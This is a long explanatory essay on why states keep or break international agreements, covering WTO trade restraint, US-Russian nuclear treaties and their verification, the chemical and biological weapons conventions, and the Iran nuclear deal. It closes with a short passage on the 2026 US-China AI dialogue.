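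Even if members other than the United States are mostly keeping their promises, they may be doing it to protect their own manufacturers rather than out of fear of one another. Many manufacturers import parts, and a tariff on those parts would hurt them directly. A government might keep its tariffs low for this reason alone, even without a court or the threat of retaliation. Interdependence would still matter in that case, but because a government that raised tariffs would harm its own economy.

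WTO economists estimate from simulations that world output would fall by 5.1% if the world trade system split into rival blocs, and by 6.9% if free trade agreements replaced it completely. These losses help explain why governments want the system to survive, but they do little to explain how a single government decides whether to protect one industry, since that government would bear only a small part of the damage if the system weakened.

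The restraint also showed signs of weakening by the middle of 2026. Members introduced 333 new restrictions in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025, and the WTO found that the increase in trade measures of all kinds extended beyond the largest economies. Members also introduced 466 measures that made trade easier, though many of these were temporary responses to the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. In most of the sectors the WTO examined, new measures to ease imports covered more trade than new restrictions did. The exceptions were electric vehicles and solar cells, where the major economies are competing hardest for market share.

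## Why did Washington and Moscow keep their nuclear limits, and why did they stop?

The United States and the Soviet Union traded little with each other, so neither could do the other much harm by closing its markets. But they depended on each other for their safety. If both built 500 more warheads, they would spend a lot of money and neither would gain an advantage. Each could safely save that money only while the other also held back.

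Missile defences threatened this arrangement. If the Soviet Union could shoot down most of the American missiles that survived a surprise attack, the United States could no longer count on being able to retaliate and would probably build more missiles to get through. In the ABM Treaty of 1972, each side therefore agreed to defend no more than two sites, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each. In 1974 they lowered the limit to one site each. Each government left most of its own cities undefended because the other did the same.

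Later treaties limited offensive weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of missiles, and New START, signed in 2010, capped each side's long-range nuclear forces. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, and New START expired in February 2026.

### What New START limited, and how each side checked

New START set three limits, which both sides had to meet by February 2018:

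- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not.

The treaty also set rules for counting warheads. The parties counted the warheads actually mounted on each missile, but they counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. For example, a country might have 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each, 240 submarine missiles with four each, and 60 bombers. That makes 700 missiles and bombers and 1,420 warheads, so the country complies. But if each bomber could carry ten weapons, the force could deliver 1,960. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), experts estimate that each side has about 1,700 warheads deployed. This is above the limit of 1,550, and the rule for bombers explains at least part of the gap. Both sides also keep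 warheads in storage, which the treaty didn't limit.

Each side had several ways to check the other's numbers.

| Measure | What it involved | How much the parties used it |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchange | Totals for warheads, missiles and bombers, with warhead numbers for each base | Every six months, until Russia stopped in 2023 |
| Notifications | Reports of changes, such as a missile going into storage | 1,800 in the first year and more than 25,000 by early 2023 |
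| Inspections | Up to ten a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites | All 18 by each side in the first year, and more than 300 in total |
| Flight-test data | Measurements from up to five missile launches a year | By agreement each year, until Russia refused to discuss it |
| Consultative commission | Meetings to settle questions about the treaty, at least twice a year | Three in the first year and none after 2021 |

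The first-year figures for inspections and notifications come from Air & Space Forces Magazine, and those for the commission come from *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The United States notified Russia whenever one of its heavy bombers spent more than 24 hours abroad, and held an exhibition to show that its B-1B bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons.

Inspectors counted warheads by sampling. At each base, their hosts declared how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. Suppose a country had 500 deployed missiles and secretly put one extra warhead on 25 of them. If inspectors checked ten missiles a year at random, the chance of finding at least one false declaration would be 1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰, or about 40%. If the country cheated on 100 missiles, the chance would be about 90%. This assumes that the hosts couldn't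 remove the extra warheads before the inspectors reached the missile. Cheating on a large scale would therefore be very risky, though inspectors could easily miss a small excess in any one year.

A state can use its own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means, to count silos, submarines and bombers without the other side's help, but they can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes the agreement as combining rules on the use of these means with a detailed database, notifications and inspections. These measures made satellites more useful, because a notification that a missile had moved gave analysts something specific to look for.

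The value of inspections and data sharing became clearer after Russia stopped both. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department was highly confident that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. However, Russia had been close to the limit of 1,550 warheads when it last shared its data, and the department thought Russia might have slightly exceeded it for part of the year. The department added that inspections wouldn't have removed all of this uncertainty.

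### How much checking is enough?

A government has to decide how large an undetected breach it can tolerate, and how likely it must be to detect a larger one. The best-known dispute over this was in early 1963, when Washington and Moscow were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven.

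Suppose the instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors a year, and five of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would give them about a 28% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven visits would give them about 55%. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. A government would still have to judge whether a 28% risk of discovery is enough to deter a cheater, and whether raising it to 55% is worth letting more foreign inspectors into the country.

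Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that no technical expert had produced either number. Each reflected a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. He cites Nancy Gallagher, a historian of the politics of nuclear verification, who argues that what a state can detect does not by itself settle whether verification is "adequate". Science limits the range of reasonable answers, because instruments have known error rates and evasion takes resources. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk is tolerable.

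They can also use the doubt to get the result they want. One way to hide a test was to explode the bomb in a very large underground cavity, which would weaken the tremor. This was physically possible, but a cheater would have needed suitable rock, a way to dig the cavity unnoticed and a way to keep radioactive gas from leaking. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and treated any chance of evasion as a reason to refuse. Supporters stressed how hard it would be and the consequences of getting caught.

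Washington and Moscow never agreed on how many inspection visits to allow. They also disagreed on other points, including how inspectors would work, so agreement on five visits might not have saved a ban that covered underground tests. The treaty they signed later in 1963 banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect explosions without inspectors.

The same evidence can also lead two administrations to different conclusions. The State Department called Russia's possible breach of the warhead limit in 2024 a "serious compliance concern" but did not find that Russia's violations threatened American security. A year later President Trump said Russia was "grossly" violating the treaty. That was a fair description even if Russia's warhead numbers had barely changed, because by then it had been refusing inspections for more than three years.

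### A radar in Siberia

Washington found the best-known breach of the ABM Treaty without any inspections. The treaty required new early-warning radars to be built along the edge of each country and face outward, because a large radar deep inside the country could also guide interceptors. Such radars take years to build, so a new one in the wrong place might be the first sign that a state was preparing to break out of the treaty.

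In 1983 American satellites photographed the unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood far inland and faced north-east, across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty allowed such radars anywhere. American officials replied that it looked almost identical to Soviet early-warning radars elsewhere. Moscow then complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain.

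The dispute lasted six years. In 1987 the Soviet government let American congressmen visit the unfinished building, and it suspended construction soon afterwards. Washington said it wouldn't conclude the START agreement on long-range weapons until the radar was gone. In 1989 Moscow agreed to take it down without conditions, and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet legislature that the radar had violated the treaty. Later accounts suggest that planners chose the site largely because building farther north, where the treaty allowed it, would have cost more.

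Even under the treaty's loose wording, nobody could plausibly call the Krasnoyarsk radar peripheral, so Moscow had to rely on the exception for space tracking. Photographs couldn't show what the radar was for, but its design and direction made that excuse hard to believe. Even so, Moscow did not give up the radar for several years. By 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, valued START and better relations with the West more than the radar, which had become a serious obstacle to them.

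### A missile with a disputed range

The INF Treaty's rule was much more exact. It banned all ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. They also inspected each other's sites until the treaty's inspection period ended in 2001.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2017 it identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia denied that any of its missiles broke the treaty. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly before running out of fuel, and an observer can't determine that distance from a photograph.

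Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how he thought Russia had hidden the breach. The treaty let a state test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, even over long distances. He said Russia fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired it over shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile ground-launched missile that could fly farther than the treaty allowed.

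In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher to journalists and foreign officers, and said its maximum range was 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away, because looking at a canister couldn't show how far the missile would fly. The other members of NATO had backed the American finding, but Washington had published little of its evidence, since publishing more could have shown Russia how it collected such information. Russia never admitted a breach, and claimed that American launchers in Romania, which Washington said were for missile defence, could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, and sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile of its own.

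| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Early-warning radars at the edge of the country, facing outward | No ground-launched missiles with a range of 500–5,500 km |
| Could outsiders see the breach? | Yes, from satellite pictures | No, only from tracking tests and other secret intelligence |
| Excuse | It tracks objects in space | It can't fly that far |
| From American discovery or accusation to outcome | Six years | Five years |
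| Outcome | Moscow admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar | The United States left the treaty |

The INF limit was more exact than the radar rule, but it did less to settle the argument because most governments couldn't measure what it limited. The exact limits on oil discharges had the same problem, and tankers ignored them. Washington could also show more of its evidence in the radar case, because a satellite picture of a building reveals much less about American intelligence methods than the tracking data from a missile test.

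Better evidence might not have saved the INF Treaty, though. In 1989 both governments wanted another arms agreement, but by 2019 each had also begun to see the treaty as a limit on how it could respond to third countries. American officials complained that year that China had built hundreds of missiles of the kind the treaty barred the United States from having. Russian leaders had been making a similar complaint about their own neighbours since at least 2007.

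### How New START ended

Both sides stopped New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States wanted to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused, and that November it postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet*. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. He said Russia couldn't let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

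Governments can make a promise more valuable by linking it to other issues, but here the link let a dispute over Ukraine damage an agreement on nuclear weapons. Washington called Moscow's suspension legally invalid and responded largely in kind, withholding its own six-monthly data from March 2023 and its notifications from June. Neither side announced that it would exceed the weapons limits, and Moscow repeatedly promised to stay within them.

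New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the two governments used it in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump didn't accept, and called the treaty a bad deal. It expired on 5 February 2026. The next day the Kremlin confirmed that American and Russian negotiators had discussed new talks in Abu Dhabi. Its spokesman, asked about a reported plan to keep the limits informally for at least six months, said any extension would have to be formal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

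Washington's main objection was that the treaty left out China. The Los Angeles Times reported that China's arsenal had grown from 200 warheads to over 600 since 2020, and Fox News cited a projection of about 1,000 by 2030. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, said a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate. China refuses to join three-way talks because its arsenal is still far smaller than the American and Russian arsenals of about 4,000 warheads each. DiNanno also complained that the treaty left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons.

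In the first version of the earlier model, mutual compliance was worth 3 a round. Suppose staying within the nuclear limits is now worth only 2 to the United States, because it thinks it needs more weapons to deter China and Russia at the same time. If the other payoffs stay the same, the smallest *d* that sustains compliance rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The United States may then abandon the limits even if Russia complies fully.

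Since the treaty expired, neither government has firmly committed to keeping or abandoning its limits. On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the country would keep to them as long as the United States did. Each side now has only its own intelligence to judge whether the other is staying within the limits (Höller 2026, *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says*).

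The US Air Force said that month that, if ordered to, it could put more warheads on its land-based missiles and make all of its B-52 bombers able to carry nuclear weapons again. According to Dir.bg's *САЩ обмислят пълна ядрена способност на всички B-52*, the 400 Minuteman III missiles carry one warhead each, but the model once carried up to three, so loading them all fully would add 800 warheads. Doing so would require modifications and enough spare warheads, and nobody has said how long it would take. The Air Force had also converted 30 of its 76 B-52s to carry only conventional weapons, and Congress has allowed it to reverse the change.

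It is less clear whether the United States has gone beyond the old limits. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported in February that the Navy had begun loading more missiles onto some submarines. Even if so, the Navy could spread the same number of warheads over more missiles. Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026) reports that in July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, accused Washington of preparing to use its spare capacity but acknowledged that it wasn't yet talking about adding warheads.

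Formal talks haven't started. Putin said on 1 October that Russia was ready to return to them, but Moscow had received no reply to its proposals, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). On 19 November, Putin, Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, signed a declaration in Shenzhen that promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the declaration set no date and did not mention negotiations on limits, and that Putin said nobody would have to comply with it. The next day his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

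### Was an arms race the punishment?

None of these treaties set a penalty for cheating. The enforcement school argues that they didn't need one, because each side knew that a large breach would restart the arms race. Dai cites a finding by Downs and colleagues that this kind of expected punishment played an important role in some US-Soviet arms agreements.

Russia's behaviour after 2022 fits this explanation quite well. The treaty legally bound it to allow inspections, share data and attend meetings, as well as to limit its weapons. Russia openly stopped doing the first three, which was unlikely to make the United States build more weapons. It seems to have largely kept to the limit on warheads, and a large breach of that limit might well have prompted an American build-up. If Russia had complied mainly out of a general respect for law, it would have had less reason to treat these duties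 differently.

But Russia may also have stayed near 1,550 warheads because it didn't want more, or because it couldn't afford them during a war. Nobody knows how many it would have deployed without the treaty. Its closeness to the limit suggests that the limit had some effect, but a government that only wanted to match the United States would have ended up with a similar number.

The managerial school can point to disputes that officials settled by talking. In the 1970s Moscow complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view. The two sides discussed this in the ABM Treaty's consultative commission, and the United States made the shelters smaller and later stopped using them. The commission was useful because both governments wanted the treaty to last. It achieved much less on the Krasnoyarsk radar, which Moscow defended in commission meetings for years.

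The end of the ABM Treaty is harder for the enforcement school to explain. The United States gave six months' notice and left in June 2002, so it broke no rule, but leaving freed it to build the defences that the treaty had prevented. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake and abandoned START II, an arms treaty that had never taken effect, but it did not start an immediate arms race. Only three weeks before the withdrawal, it had signed a new treaty reducing nuclear weapons. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and called them Russia's answer to the American withdrawal.

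Russia was too poor in 2002 to respond quickly, so the threat that had protected the treaty during the Cold War was much weaker. The American officials who decided to withdraw were out of office long before Putin showed off the new weapons. The threat of an arms race can deter a breach only if the other side can afford one and the leaders tempted to cheat expect it to start soon enough to matter to them.

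## What happens when the forbidden thing looks like ordinary industry?

A long-range missile in a silo has no civilian use, so Washington and Moscow could count each other's silos without arguing about what they were for. Many other dangerous technologies are dual use, with both permitted and forbidden uses. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A treaty on such technology has to distinguish the forbidden use from the permitted one, and inspectors have to be able to see the difference.

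### A ban on purposes

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to make or keep germs and toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This wording covers germs that nobody has discovered yet. But a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, and the convention sets no numerical limit on the amount. It also has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

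The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave the United States no right to send inspectors. Much of what Western governments later learned came from a Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with the United States and Britain, but it never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits stopped within a few years.

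The United States couldn't easily have responded to this breach by restarting its own biological weapons programme. It had given up those weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they added little to its nuclear weapons, so restarting the programme would have cost money for little benefit.

The parties later tried to add inspections, and in September 1994 a special conference agreed on a mandate for negotiations (Dando and Whitby, 2025, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*). By 2001 the chairman had produced a draft protocol of about 200 pages that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. The United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that the visits would probably miss a determined cheater but could expose biodefence work and company secrets. According to Daley, the negotiators also disagreed about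 export controls.

The United States also had several secret biodefence projects whose legality under the convention was in question, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. In one, officials built a small germ production plant from equipment anyone could buy, to find out how easily a terrorist group or a hostile state could do the same. The plant made only harmless microbes. An inspector who found a similar plant in another country would have had good reason for suspicion but would have had to take the owner's word for its purpose.

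### Lists, quantities and inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans weapons by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted use and its type and quantity fit that use. But this convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

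| Schedule | Example | Main rule | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: few uses except as weapons | Sarin | A state may hold one tonne in total | Declared production sites |
| 2: some industrial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Plants usually declare more than 1 tonne a year | Usually above 10 tonnes |
| 3: large-scale industrial uses | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes |

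A factory that makes 50 tonnes of phosgene a year has to declare its production but won't get a routine inspection. The thresholds let the OPCW concentrate on the plants that could contribute most to an arsenal.

The general ban covers what the schedules leave out. Chlorine is on none of them because waterworks and factories use so much of it, but using it as a weapon is still a breach. The ban also covered the Novichok nerve agent used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, which was not on the schedules at the time. The parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 the following year.

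Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States almost 28,000. OPCW inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last of these weapons in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. The treaty wasn't the only cause, since Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and Washington and Moscow had agreed on deep cuts in 1990. But inspectors let each side confirm that the other was destroying its weapons.

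Syria's declaration under the convention was incomplete. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria joined the convention within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW staff kept finding gaps in the declaration, and Syria amended it many times. Investigators also concluded that government forces had used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined, including in a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017.

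The inspectors established that Syria had broken the rules, but governments couldn't agree on a response. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint UN-OPCW team that had blamed Damascus. The OPCW's members then gave the organisation its own power to identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote, a mild penalty for a government fighting for survival. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said more than 100 sites might have been linked to the programme, several times as many as his government had declared.

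### Why nobody has demanded a challenge inspection

Under the chemical convention, any party can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory, including at undeclared sites, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members object within 12 hours. The host can cover sensitive equipment, and the inspectors can stay for up to 84 hours. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though several have publicly accused others of cheating.

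A request for an inspection could easily backfire. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a site hides forbidden work, but the host has several days to clean up, so inspectors would find evidence only 40% of the time if the suspicion is right. There is then a 68% chance that they find nothing. If they do find nothing, the government should still be about 71% sure of its suspicion, but the host would present the inspection as proof of innocence.

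The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the site, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. States have therefore preferred less confrontational methods, such as asking the OPCW for technical help, as Britain did after Salisbury. Years of disuse have made the problem worse, because the first request for a challenge inspection would now look exceptionally hostile. The threat of one may still deter some cheating, but it deters less if cheaters notice that nobody ever asks for one.

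### Exact limits on Iran

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their civilian nuclear work. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements. If a plant started with 100 kilograms of uranium, received 20 and shipped 30, it should have 90 left. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved the material. A seal doesn't stop anyone from opening a container, but it shows if someone has. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that devices for monitoring AI chips should likewise reveal tampering, because making them impossible to tamper with is unrealistic.

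The treaty doesn't ban enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, most power reactors need 3–5%, and bomb designers usually want about 90%. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for either use. In 1991 it became clear that Iraq had passed inspections at its declared sites while building a weapons programme elsewhere. This led the IAEA to develop the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

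In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to much tighter limits in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kilograms of it in gaseous form (about 203 kilograms of uranium), and enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. These limits were due to end after 10 or 15 years. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol.

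The limits were meant to keep Iran at least a year from having enough material for a bomb, and each depended on the others. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and producing a bomb's worth of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium takes about 5,400 of them. If each old centrifuge produced 0.9 units a year, 5,060 centrifuges would need about 14 months, or about 12 if Iran started with the permitted stockpile. Without the limit on the stockpile, Iran could have saved up 840 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67%, and the same machines could have turned it into a bomb's worth in about four months.

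From January 2016 the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within these limits. Iran twice went slightly over its limit of 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors use, and corrected this by sending the excess abroad. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. He objected that the deal's limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or support for armed groups. Israel had just published stolen Iranian documents about past weapons work, but these mostly concerned the years before 2004.

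| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | The United States leaves the deal |
| July 2019 | Iran exceeds the stockpile and enrichment limits |
| January 2021 | Iran enriches uranium to 20% |
| February 2021 | Iran stops applying the Additional Protocol |
| April 2021 | Iran enriches uranium to 60% |
| June 2025 | The IAEA's board finds Iran in breach of its safeguards duties; Israel and then the United States bomb its nuclear sites |
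| August 2025 | Britain, France and Germany start the process of restoring UN sanctions |
| September 2025 | The sanctions return |

Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, then broke them in steps that it said it would reverse if it got the promised economic benefits. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. If enriched further, this would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's usual measure, and Iran had already done most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade.

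If one of the other parties complained that Iran had breached the deal, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China couldn't protect Iran with a veto. This rule resembles the one that WTO rulings stand unless every member rejects them. The United States tried to use the process in 2020, but most of the council said it had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany, which had remained in the deal, succeeded in 2025, though Iran, Russia and China disputed whether the sanctions were valid.

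The deal had no comparable penalty for an American withdrawal. Its rules were precise, but it was a political agreement rather than a binding treaty, and Iran's only remedy was to stop complying itself. This remedy was weak because the two countries' dependence was unequal. The United States bought very little from Iran, while Iran needed to export oil and use international banks. European governments wanted to keep trading, but many of their companies left Iran because they feared losing access to the American market. The United States could therefore impose heavy losses on Iran while losing little itself, and Iran's gradual breaches didn't persuade it to return to the deal.

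After the bombing in 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, then allowed some inspections at undamaged sites. In November the agency still couldn't verify Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, and Iran cancelled a September agreement on resuming inspections. Ten years after the deal, inspectors knew much less about Iran's uranium than they had while it was in force.

### When proving compliance is dangerous

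In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely agree to avoid the cost of an arms race because the inspections required would make them easier to attack. Letting inspectors go anywhere could remove the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for why agreements are rare. But inspectors who can see that a base has no forbidden weapons can also see how to attack it, so states refuse.

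Their model involves one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Let *p* be the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds and *q* the chance that the other side detects an attempt that fails. *S* is the total amount the two states gain from having a deal, *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than under the punishment, and *k* is the cost of arming. As before, *d* is the weight a state gives to the next round. In a simple version of their condition, a deal can deter secret cheating when

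*d*[*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)]*S* ≥ *dpG* − *k*.

The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose if the deal collapses, and the right side is its expected gain from cheating. For illustration, if *d* is 0.9, *p* is 0.1, *S* is 1, *G* is 5 and *k* is 0.05, *q* has to be at least 38%. A more valuable weapon requires closer monitoring. If *G* rises to 8, *q* has to be at least 72%.

But beyond some point, monitoring reveals so many of the other state's weaknesses that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the deal. If that point comes at a *q* of 60%, a deal can work in the first example but not in the second. This problem doesn't arise when a state's own satellites and spies can detect cheating well enough, because the deal then needs no inspectors.

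Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its forbidden weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Coe and Vaynman think a neutral monitor could avoid the problem in principle, but only if both sides trust it to report cheating and keep everything else secret.

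The theory explains the failure of the biological protocol quite well. American officials thought the proposed visits would reveal too little about cheating and too much unrelated information. The theory also fits the design of the Iran deal. Coe and Vaynman note that inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, because access to the bases could have helped an enemy choose targets. The attacks of 2025 suggest that Iran's fear was reasonable. However, the locations of its main enrichment sites had been public for years, and nobody outside the governments involved knows whether inspection data helped the attackers.

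### When nobody can tell the difference

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe argue that this problem depends on how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology, and on how many other activities rely on it. Cheating is harder to detect when civilian equipment is similar to military equipment and can quickly be converted to military use. Wide use makes inspections riskier, because inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the treaty. Where a technology has both problems, they expect a "dead zone" in which almost no agreement can work.

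They tested this on 24 military technologies, splitting some by period. In the 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed because Moscow refused inspections. By the 1970s, the missiles were in silos while space rockets still stood on large open launch pads, which made an agreement easier. For satellites, agreement became harder. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s armies and businesses both relied on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

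Civilian nuclear technology is hard to distinguish from military nuclear technology, but it has few uses. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states can therefore accept close inspections, since a visit to an enrichment plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. The other two cases fit this explanation less well.

| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Range of military uses | Range of civilian uses | Result |
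|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Hard | Narrow | Narrow | Close inspections |
| Chemical | Hard | Narrow | Wide | Close inspections |
| Biological, since 1953 | Hard | Narrow | Wide | No inspections |

Vaynman and Volpe rate chemical and biological technology the same on every measure, yet they put only biological technology in the dead zone. They place chemical weapons elsewhere because those weapons have a narrow military role, but they say the same of biological weapons. Their measures therefore can't explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't.

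The amount of material a weapons programme needs may explain part of the difference. An army needs many tonnes of nerve agent to fight a war, so limits measured in tonnes are useful. A laboratory can grow large amounts of bacteria from a small vial, so inspectors who count what it has in storage learn much less about what it could soon produce. Politics probably mattered too. Negotiators finished the chemical convention just after the Cold War, when relations were unusually good, and chemical companies helped design inspections that would protect their trade secrets.

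Neither theory explains why the Soviet Union signed the biological convention and then broke it on such a scale. Coe and Vaynman could answer that an agreement the Soviet Union broke from the start wasn't an arms control deal in their sense. But then other governments can learn very little from a state's signature, and they took years to discover that the Soviet Union was breaking the convention.

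The theories also explain little about what happens after inspectors finish their work. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that a detected cheater gets punished, but Russia protected Syria from most of the consequences. The model also assumes that what each side wants is fixed and known to the other. Monitoring was good enough to show that Iran was complying with its deal, but the United States left because a new president thought the deal was bad. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge a similar limit when they write that the end of the ABM Treaty had nothing to do with the problems they study. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that one should ask whether rivals have political reasons to negotiate at all before asking how to verify an agreement.

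Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because military and civilian systems will look alike and both armies and businesses will use them widely. In their appendix, they give semiconductors and high-performance computers the same unfavourable ratings. They suggest regulating how states use such technology instead of whether they own it, but accept that other states could then respond only after the harm was done.

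The Iran deal suggests another approach, which is to ban some peaceful activities as well so that violations are easier to recognise. Uranium enriched to 20% has peaceful uses, such as fuel for research reactors, but the deal barred Iran from producing it. Inspectors who found any would have known that Iran had broken the limit without having to work out what the uranium was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a more extreme version for the period between the world wars, when the great powers could have made limits on armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian cars and trucks.

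## What would an AI treaty limit, and how precisely can the limit be written?

In September 2026 Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for discussing AI incidents. In November he met President Trump again in Shenzhen. According to the American account, they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Neither commitment defines its main terms or limits chips, training runs or models.

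### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Each government published its own summary of the September deal. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

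| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI) | AI |
| Purpose of the dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

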